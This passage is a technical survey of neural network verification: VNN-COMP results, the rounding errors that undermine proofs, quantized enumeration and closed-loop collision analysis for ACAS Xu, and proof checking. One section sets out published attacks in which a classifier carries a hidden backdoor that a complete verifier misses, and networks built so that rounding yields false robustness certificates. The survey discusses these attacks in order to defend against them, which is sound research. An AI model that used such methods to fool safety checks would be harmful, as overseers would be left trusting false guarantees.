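Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had 16 sets of problems, each of which at least half of the contestants had voted to include, and the extended track had nine. The organizers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost and generally allowed at most six hours for a set. The best tool on each set received 100 points and the others a proportional score, so a set with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080.

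α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT (1,430), PyRAT (1,228), CORA (987), NNV (796), nnenum (740) and SobolBox (593). Contestants could adjust their tools to the kinds of problems in advance, though they had to fix the settings before seeing the final ones. Someone applying the same tools to a new network may therefore get worse results.

The 2026 contest had 13 tools from 11 teams, with 24 regular and six extended problem sets. The organizers presented the results in July. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 of 2,400 points, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. This percentage is weak evidence of how well it handles large networks, because nearly a third of the problems involve networks with only about 4,000 parameters (the values learned in training).

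Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool that wrote most of the program. Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs in the regular track, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it there. This is good evidence of its quality, but it only means that no contestant found an acceptable counterexample to any of those proofs.

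### When verifiers disagree

A verdict of "proved" currently comes with nothing as easy to check as a counterexample, though the organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding, so they published two sets of scores. Under the strict scoring, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when the organizers reran it, while the tolerant scoring allowed an error of one millionth. The choice of scoring greatly changed the number of wrong answers in the regular track.

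| Verifier | Wrong answers, strict scoring | Wrong answers, tolerant scoring |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox runs the network on well-spread sample inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. This method is not sound, and SobolBox is not presented as a sound verifier. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems in one set, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. Under the strict scoring, SobolBox still received credit for 795 correct proofs on that set. At least 362 of those must contradict α,β-CROWN counterexamples that were accepted under the same scoring.

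Something similar happened on a set of 200 image-classification problems. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, received credit for 190 proofs and won the set under strict scoring. α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same problems, so for at least 19 of them a proof and a counterexample were both counted as correct. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its unusually high number of proofs. In 2026, NNV claimed only 93 proofs on a set of the same kind.

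Strict scoring therefore overstated what some tools had proved. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly, and it can overturn another tool's proof only if the network's output breaks the property without any tolerance. A counterexample whose output falls short of breaking the property by up to 0.0001 still earns points but does not count against the other tool.

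Verifiers still gave wrong answers in 2026. The organizers counted 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, partly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. These totals combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, so they don't directly measure how often a reported proof is false.

### Large networks around single images

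VNN-COMP includes networks thousands of times larger than those in ACAS Xu. The largest, VGGNet16, classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. But each problem covers only slight changes to some of those values in one photograph, and in the easiest problems only a single pixel changes. This property, called local robustness, is much narrower than one that covers every photograph.

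Results from 2026 show how the size of the network, the number of inputs and the scope of the property vary across the contest.

| Problem set | What one problem covers | Inputs | Parameters | Most problems settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | All states of a control system within stated limits | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | A range of aircraft encounters | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
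| cGAN | Small changes to the settings of an image generator | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| CORA benchmark | Small changes to one image | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small changes to one image | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

Local robustness verification has scaled to image classifiers with millions of parameters, but the proofs over a whole input space in this table are for control networks with at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The cGAN problems suggest that much larger networks can be verified if they have few inputs and each input can vary only slightly.

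A local proof can cover more inputs than any computer could enumerate, yet only a negligible share of the input space. A CIFAR image has 3,072 color values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. If every value can move up or down by one level, a proof around a single image covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, of them. Proving robustness around every image in a test set leaves the rest of the input space unchecked, apart from what one can infer statistically about similar images.

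Even these local proofs often depend on training the network to make them easier. Kaulen used such training to produce six image classifiers for the 2026 contest and tried to verify the local robustness of each on 10,000 test images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. On the hardest network, 14% of the problems timed out. That network classified 85% of the original images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that only 60% would still be classified correctly if each color value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. Two other networks, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified only 57% to 58% of the original images correctly, and about 35% were proved to stay correct under every allowed change.

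Transformers are even harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operations, which are difficult to bound. For the contest's transformer problems, the α,β-CROWN team therefore replaced one standard component and used small image classifiers, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, far fewer than in the other image networks.

In the contest's language problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The verifier checks only the second network, so it doesn't have to handle a transformer. The property it tries to prove is that the network correctly classifies every point in a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems and found that the property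 was false in 647 of them. Most points in such a box don't come from any of the rewordings, so a counterexample need not correspond to a sentence that a user could write.

Verifiers can also prove broader properties of an image-based network if the images it can receive are limited. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak's problems concern a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The verified version adds an image generator in front of the controller, so the only inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA and nnenum each settled all 60 problems, which were to determine whether the controller stayed close to a simpler linear description. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the stated limits,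 but a real camera may produce images that the generator cannot.

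## Listing every quantized input of an ACAS Xu network, and the problem of rounding error

A verifier for the ACAS Xu networks has to cover every real value that the five inputs can take. In 2021 Jia and Rinard proposed changing the controller so that it rounds each sensor reading to the grid of the original lookup table before passing it to the network. Only 860,672 different inputs could then reach the network, and a verifier could run it on all of them in under a second.

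### Rounding sensor readings to a grid

The rounding step is an extra layer q in front of the network f, so the controller computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). If the grid values start at b and are a distance s apart, the layer computes

q(x) = s · round((x − b)/s) + b

The grid has 41 values each for the intruder's direction and heading, from −180 to 180 degrees in steps of 9. Each aircraft's speed can be 50, 100, 150 or 200 feet per second. The 32 distances, from 0 to 56,000 feet, are unevenly spaced, so the layer looks up the nearest one.

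The rounding layer doesn't affect training, because the training data consist of grid points, which it leaves unchanged. Engineers can therefore add it to a network after training. For readings between grid points, the layer gives the network the nearest grid point, much as the table-based system used the nearest entry. Jia and Rinard cite Julian and colleagues' simulations as evidence that this rounding is accurate enough for collision avoidance. But those simulations used the table's own scores, which a network only approximates.

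One pass over the whole grid is enough to check any number of specifications.

The full list of outputs is itself a lookup table that could replace the network, but the network takes up much less storage. Five scores for each of the 860,672 states would take up about 17 MB in single precision, while the smaller of Jia and Rinard's two networks has about 10,800 parameters, which take up 43 KB.

### The experiment on property 9

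Jia and Rinard could not use the original networks. The trained weights were public, but the grid values for speed were not, and the developers said that regulations prevented them from releasing the training data or source code. The developers suggested HorizontalCAS, an open-source system that generates similar tables. Its networks have only three inputs because it fixes both speeds, so Jia and Rinard modified it to vary the speeds and trained two new networks. The small one has five hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and the large one has seven layers of 100.

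The small network chose the same advisory as the table at 96.87% of the grid points and the large one at 98.54%. These percentages are exact for the rounded domain because they come from running every state. The small network disagreed with the table in about 27,000 states and the large one in about 12,600.

Jia and Rinard checked only property 9, which requires a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby and the previous advisory was "weak right". The other properties have limits outside the new table. Property 1, for example, concerns an aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the table stops at 200. Jia and Rinard also ran ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that uses bound propagation and splits the inputs, for comparison.

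| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, all real inputs within the property's limits | 0.622 seconds | 171.239 seconds |
| Enumeration, 60 states within the limits | 0.002 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 states | 0.384 seconds | 0.866 seconds |

Enumeration used one processor core, while ReluVal used several. Moving from the small network to the large one multiplied ReluVal's time by 275 but the time for full enumeration by only 2.3. In enumeration, a larger network makes each run slower but doesn't change the number of runs.

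The comparison is still somewhat unfair to ReluVal, because ReluVal has to cover all real inputs within the limits, while enumeration covers 60 points. ReluVal is also several years older than the verifiers in the recent contests.

Jia and Rinard reported how long the check took but not whether property 9 held. They also gave the required advisory as "strong left" in one place and "weak right" in another. The experiment is therefore good evidence about speed, but it doesn't show that either network is safe.

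The figure of 60 states is also too low. By Jia and Rinard's definition, the check should include every grid point that a reading within the property's limits can round to. Property 9 covers directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians. The grid values −0.314 and −0.157 are in this range, but a reading of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside it. Including −0.471 raises the count to at least 90. The mistake is easy to fix, because a run over the whole grid already includes the missing states.

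### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the controller with the rounding layer. Without that layer, the network can receive inputs between grid points, which enumeration hasn't checked.

Keeping the quantization layer gives the controller less precise information. The layer can shift the intruder's measured direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 550 feet to the side at a distance of 7,000 feet. It also moves readings outside the grid to the nearest edge, so it would treat a speed of 1,145 feet per second as 200.

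Running the network on one grid point gives the output for every reading that rounds to that point. The headings in property 9 span less than 0.6 degrees and include one grid value. A result for that value also holds for headings up to 4.5 degrees away.

A finer grid would reduce the rounding error but take longer to check. Making the grid ten times finer in all five dimensions would multiply the number of points by 100,000. Running them all would take about 10.7 hours at the small network's speed and 24 hours at the large one's, which is acceptable for a check that only has to be done once. Making the grid ten times finer again would raise the small network's time to about 120 years. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding closely related inputs together, so that the grid leaves out combinations that never occur, but the method still suits only networks with a few inputs that can tolerate coarse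 rounding.

### Where rounding error enters

Enumeration can also avoid the rounding errors that may undermine other proofs. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones, and rounds after every operation. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give a simple example:

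10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ = 0

10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 = 2020

The computer works from left to right. In the first line, 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it is lost to rounding. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition, and different software and hardware add up the values in a neural network in different orders.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes two places where rounding can invalidate a proof. The verifier may make rounding errors in its own calculations and so reach a wrong conclusion even about the mathematical network, and the deployed network also rounds as it runs.

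According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic, both in their own calculations and in the deployed network. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness in the description they wrote for Kaulen and colleagues. Murray lists PyRAT among the tools that control rounding in their own calculations, but not among those that account for it in the deployed network.

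### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find inputs that make a verifier's claims false. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns each question into an optimization problem for a solver such as Gurobi. The networks were small classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). Starting from an image for which MIPVerify had proved local robustness, the attack had three steps:

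1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an allowed change that brings the image as close as possible to a wrong answer.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, until the network gives a wrong answer on a real computer.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five implementations of the same network operations, some for CPUs and some for GPUs. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once with each implementation and dataset. With the implementation most prone to rounding error, they succeeded in 32 of 64 cases. In all 82, MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed.

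These images were deliberately placed at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the results don't give the failure rate for ordinary images. Jia and Rinard reject a safety margin as a remedy because nothing guarantees that the margin is larger than the rounding error, especially if an attacker designs the network. An example of such a margin is proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999.

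Zombori and colleagues designed such a network, with a neuron that can receive the sum ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but a solver that adds the 1 to ω first loses it to rounding and gets 0. The neuron therefore works as a switch in the deployed network, while the verifier treats it as always off. The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three different solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong verdict every time.

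They then used the switch to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the classifier gives the digit after the one it would otherwise have chosen. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, and the robustness property allowed changes of up to 0.1, so an allowed change could always activate the backdoor. 100% of the test images were therefore vulnerable, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the backdoor.

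Weights as large as 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, but Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can spread them over 20 or 50 layers. They also found that randomly changing every weight by up to a billionth of its value defends against the attack. This doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, but it stops the two large weights from cancelling, so the backdoor either stops working or becomes detectable by the verifier. In a modified network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images. The defense is specific to this attack, and they expect that other attacks are possible.

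### Including rounding in the proof

A complete verifier tries to determine exactly where a property stops holding, so even a tiny error can change its verdict. Murray asked whether a more cautious method would be safe. The method computes a number L that limits how quickly the gap between the winning score and another score can shrink as the input changes. If this gap is m, and the input can change by at most ε, the answer cannot change as long as

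m > Lε

This check must hold for every competing answer. L is usually larger than necessary, and the excess might be enough to cover rounding errors. Murray tested a program that its developers had formally verified. The program applied this check in exact fractions, so the network itself was the only source of rounding error.

The program issued false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual sizes, Murray's search found no false certificates among the certified test images.

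The result was different for a network designed to produce large rounding errors. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and canceled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and L stays the same. But in floating point, the large numbers cause rounding errors that can exceed the differences between the scores.

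The modified classifier got 98.33% of the test images right, down from 98.40%, and the program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Murray found that 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes led to 204 false certificates for a classifier of clothing and 370, or 7.9% of those issued, for a classifier of color photographs. The true numbers may be higher, because the search could have missed some.

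For networks trained in the ordinary way, rounding error therefore seems unlikely to overturn a proof with a reasonable margin. It is a more serious problem when the person submitting a network for certification has a reason to cheat.

To account for rounding, Murray calculates how much it could change the gap anywhere in the region and requires m to exceed Lε by at least that much. In single precision, this stricter requirement reduced the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified. The share fell from 95.40% to 95.17% for the digit classifier and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10, though measuring the network's rounding errors beforehand raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. In double precision, the method lost no certificates. It certified nothing for the networks designed to cause trouble, which is the safe outcome.

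Another approach is to translate the network into C code and give it to a general-purpose program verifier that models floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such verifiers on 912 problems. In the basic configuration, ESBMC settled 162 correctly and none incorrectly, and left 750 unsettled. CBMC settled 371 correctly and 121 incorrectly. Murray notes that the networks in this test had at most 170,000 parameters, so precise models of floating-point arithmetic remain hard to use even on fairly small networks.

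### Proofs that another program can check

A simpler program can catch errors in a verifier's own calculations by checking a proof that the verifier supplies when it reports that a property holds. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* introduced this method for Marabou, Reluplex's successor, in 2022.

The earlier example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) shows what such a proof contains. The property was that y never exceeds 0.6. The verifier split on the first ReLU, whose output is f₁, and the second ReLU's output is f₂. If the first ReLU is on, a violation would have to satisfy all of these constraints:

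y ≥ 0.6

f₂ ≥ x − 0.5

f₁ − f₂ − y = 0

x − f₁ = 0

Adding the inequalities gives x ≥ x + 0.1, which is impossible, so this case contains no violation. If the first ReLU is off, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is at least 0, and a similar sum gives 0 ≥ 0.6, which is also impossible.

A proof for a larger network is a tree of such cases. For each final case, it lists the number to multiply each constraint by before adding them. These multipliers are all 1 in the first case above. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how Marabou builds the tree during its search, adding a branch whenever it splits on a ReLU. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and then does the sums, so it doesn't have to search.

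If a rounding error made the verifier miss a violation, the sums fail in at least one case and the checker warns the user. The check can also fail when the property is true but the proof contains a mistake. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) suggests giving only the failed case to another solver.

The checker also has to be reliable, and Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic too (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). Formally verifying a checker is much easier than formally verifying a whole verifier, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls "close to infeasible". Researchers have built one formally verified checker, but according to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), it lacks some basic optimizations and so works only with small networks.

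PICID combines Marabou with a logic solver and writes its proofs in a standard format that an existing program, Carcara, can check in exact arithmetic. Carcara is not formally verified either, but it has much less code than PICID, and people also use it for other kinds of proofs. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID gave one wrong verdict, and the proof check pointed to the steps that might have caused it. The proofs don't cover the preprocessing that turns the network into equations, so an error there could go unnoticed.

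Producing proofs also makes verification slower. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the proofs use a lot of memory and that the verifier must turn off some of its optimizations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing unnecessary steps reduces proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88% on average.

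A checked proof would stop Zombori and colleagues' attack, provided the error didn't occur in preprocessing, because the backdoor exists in the mathematical network and no valid proof of robustness is possible. A checked proof would not stop Murray's attack, because the program already used exact arithmetic and the false certificates came from rounding in the deployed network.

### When running every input avoids the problem

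When enumeration runs the network on the same hardware and software that will be used in deployment, the results already include any rounding error, which is why Jia and Rinard describe the method as exact. It also needs no proof checker, but the program that lists the inputs and compares the outputs must still be correct, as the missing states for property 9 show.

The results apply to a deployed system only if it performs the same operations in the same order. Jia and Rinard ran many states at a time on a workstation. An aircraft would normally process one at a time on different hardware, and its software might add up the values in a different order. The resulting small difference in rounding could change the advisory in a state where two scores are almost equal. To obtain the guarantee, engineers would have to repeat the enumeration on the aircraft's hardware or an accurate simulation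 of it, and do so again after any update that affects the calculations.

Even running the network once on every input is not enough if the order of addition can vary between runs, as it can on parallel hardware. The network may then give different outputs for the same input, and a single run shows only one of them. Engineers could require a fixed order, or check that the gap between the best two scores for every input is larger than any possible rounding error.

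Jia and Rinard's paper on attacks suggests a way to make all implementations agree. If every value entering a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If floating-point error never changes a sum by more than E, and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact answer. The order of addition then no longer matters, and a proof in exact arithmetic also holds for the deployed network.

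## Checking the ACAS Xu networks together with the moving aircraft

The ACAS Xu checks described so far each concern a single advisory. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories, because each turn changes the situation for the next advisory. Closed-loop verification checks a controller together with the motion it causes. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, pointed out that nobody had proved that the 45 networks prevent collisions from every starting position. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof but found collisions.

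### The flight model

Bak and Tran assume that the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system) and the intruder both fly at constant speed, that the intruder never turns, and that the sensors are perfect. The network gives an advisory once a second, and the ownship immediately turns at exactly the advised rate. The two aircraft either stay at the same altitude throughout or reach the same altitude at a known time.

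These assumptions all favor the system. Real intruders maneuver and real pilots react late, so a proof under these assumptions would be only a first step. But a collision under them cannot be caused by a bad sensor or a slow pilot.

An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, just outside the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision ("collision" below) if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The ownship's speed ranges from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200.

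If the ownship's velocity has components vₓ and vᵧ and it turns at c radians per second, the velocity changes at the rates

vₓ′ = −c·vᵧ and vᵧ′ = c·vₓ

Each advisory fixes c for one second, and during that second the equations are linear, so one matrix per advisory gives the state one second later. The backward search uses the inverse of that matrix to get the state one second earlier.

### Searching backward from a collision

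Like Jia and Rinard, Bak and Tran round values before running the network. They round the aircraft's relative position, the ownship's heading and the two speeds, whereas Jia and Rinard rounded the distance and angles that the network receives. This divides the possible states into cells whose sides are flat and stay flat when the matrix moves a cell forward or backward in time.

The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Only the collision states have to be divided up in advance. Since only relative positions and headings matter, the intruder can always be at the origin and flying east. Four squares then cover the ownship's possible positions, and there are 240 ranges of heading, 11 of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, five previous advisories and two vertical cases:

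4 × 240 × 11 × 12 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 cells

For each cell, the search runs as follows:

1. Undo one second of flight under the advisory that the ownship has just followed.
2. List the rounded states that overlap the resulting region. Run the network on each of them, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before.
3. Keep the states in which the network gives the advisory assumed in step 1. The others cannot lead to this collision.
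4. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of the remaining states, report a path from the start of an encounter to a collision. Otherwise return to step 1 with the remaining states.

This is backward reachability. If every branch of the search runs out of states, no encounter can end in that cell. If this happens for all the cells, the rounded system is safe. Like enumeration, the search only has to run the networks.

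A path in the rounded system may not exist in the original, because the network may give a different advisory for the exact state than for the rounded one. Bak and Tran therefore take a starting point from the path and simulate the encounter using the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, they halve one of the three step sizes and search again. They prove that this process always ends in either a real collision in the original system or a safety proof for a rounded one, which would not show that the original is safe.

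### Collisions without rounding

On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, the aircraft still collided. The search stops once it finds a collision, so it doesn't count all the unsafe encounters. Bak and Tran described four unsafe encounters in detail, and they found the last two by searching narrower speed ranges.

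| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Length (seconds) | Final distance (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 58 | 309 |
| Intruder approaching from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61 | 254 |
| Fast ownship, different altitudes at first | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | 499 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | about 160 | 471 |

In the first encounter, the network advised a turn at the first check after the intruder came into range. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help because the ownship was so slow. But the ownship flew nearly 8,000 feet after that first advisory, so a better series of turns might also have been enough.

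The second is more worrying. The ownship was moving clear of the intruder's path, and judging from the starting positions and speeds, the two would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if both had flown straight. The network advised a long right turn that brought the ownship back into the intruder's path. Julian and colleagues had found fewer collisions with the network than with the table in simulations, but a lower average can still include collisions that the system itself causes.

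In the fourth encounter, the network advised a weak left turn for 86 seconds while the intruder moved around behind the ownship. When the intruder passed directly behind, its measured direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory switched to a strong right turn. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.

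Random simulation can find some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal assumptions and repeated this 100 times for each vertical case. Each batch contained an average of about 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. The simulations missed less typical collisions, such as the one the backward search found with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. In the 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, no intruder slower than 928 feet per second collided with the other aircraft.

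The 45 networks are a proposed compression of an early ACAS Xu prototype, so these collisions are not evidence about a system in service. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the lookup table, so their results don't show how many of the faults come from the compression rather than the original design.

### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They halved the steps for position and speed, which gave 3.7 million cells. In about 32 minutes, the search showed that the rounded system could not reach any of them. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and further refinement produced the third collision in the table.

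The proof could miss collisions because the model checks for them only once a second. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 1,200 feet per second close at 2,400 feet per second and can cross the 1,000-foot collision circle between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The one-second interval doesn't affect the collisions they found, since all of those occurred at a check.

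Searching backward also took much less computing than an earlier forward analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved the safety of HorizontalCAS, the simplified open-source system that Jia and Rinard later adapted. According to Bak and Tran, this took 227 processor-hours and 74 million cells, even though both speeds were fixed. With the same fixed speeds, their backward search took 61 seconds, or about two processor-hours across the whole machine, to prove that the larger ACAS Xu networks are safe when their inputs are rounded. It did not prove that the original system, without rounding, is safe. The forward method, however, can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

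### Why the earlier proofs did not rule this out

The collisions are consistent with everything Katz and colleagues proved, because none of their ten properties covers any state in the four published encounters. For example, properties 1 and 2 apply only when the ownship is faster than the intruder, and properties 3 and 4 only when the intruder is straight ahead. In these encounters the intruder approached from the side or from behind. The same collisions could therefore still happen even if every network satisfied all ten properties.

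Adding more properties of the same kind would help only if someone could show that together they prevent collisions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with a rule that lists the safe actions in each state and a proof that following the rule prevents collisions for an unlimited time. For a car following another, the rule might always allow full braking but allow other accelerations only when the car could still stop in time. A verifier then has to show that the network always chooses an action the rule allows. This is again a property of a single output, but combined with the proof about the motion, it guarantees that the whole system avoids collisions.

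Teuber and colleagues applied this method to VerticalCAS, another simplified open-source system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They checked eight networks with 270 ReLUs each, for intruders in level flight. Two passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, and listing every region of counterexamples took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one counterexample, the network first advised a climb and then a descent, which led to a collision six seconds later.

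This guarantee has no time limit and needs no rounding. Teuber and colleagues object that methods which require rounding analyze only a substitute for the real system. The objection applies to Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft but not to the collisions they found, which they confirmed without rounding. Teuber and colleagues' result leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories. The two networks that passed also had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

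### Closed-loop verification in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify moving systems, with a category for systems steered by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The tools are CORA, CROWN-Reach (which builds on α,β-CROWN), immrax and JuliaReach. They mostly work forward, computing a region that contains every state the system could reach at each moment. These regions are usually somewhat too large, and the excess can grow from step to step until the result is useless.

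The aircraft benchmark is a version of VerticalCAS with 100 ReLUs per network. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at one of four speeds, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The full specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to an advisory, but the tools checked only one choice each second.

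When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved safety for the two slower descents and found violations for the two faster ones. CORA and CROWN-Reach also tried the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. With that choice, only the slowest descent was safe. Each case took less than half a second, but the starting conditions were a tiny part of those Bak and Tran searched.

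Results on some of the other benchmarks varied more. Times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time span | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance | 6 | 5 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | not proved |
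| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 6 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 | proved for a smaller starting region, 227 | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

On the robot benchmark, CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the ordinary controller as one trained on whole sets of states. The immrax results cover only six problems and assume that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so they are not directly comparable.

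Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach became faster on several problems but the set of solved problems hardly changed from 2025. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the guarantees cover only seconds of operation from a limited starting region.

Two of the researchers behind Reluplex have since worked on a tool called CLIPPER, introduced in September in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). CLIPPER calculates bounds for the network and the equations of motion together, and can split on either a ReLU or a range of states at any moment in the encounter. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on versions of 12 problems from the 2025 competition in which time advances in fixed steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true specifications, one more than CORA. No tool in the comparison proved the other two, which were for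 the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

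## Binarized networks and exact counts over every bit pattern

The rounding layer for ACAS Xu limited which inputs could reach the network, but the network still calculated in floating point. In a binarized network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron outputs 0 or 1. Engineers developed these networks because they use little memory and run quickly on small devices. They also suit exact verification, because a binarized network with n input bits and one output bit is a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2ⁿ inputs.

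Enumeration works up to about 40 bits. At a million runs a second, checking 2⁴⁰ inputs would take 13 days. A 16 × 16 black-and-white image has 256 bits, so there are 2²⁵⁶ such images, or about 10⁷⁷. For domains of this size, a solver can search for a violating input, or a compiler can turn the network into a diagram that makes it possible to count inputs without listing them.

### A neuron with three inputs

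A neuron with inputs A, B and C, weights 1, 1 and −1, and a threshold of 1 outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1.

| A | B | C | A + B − C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
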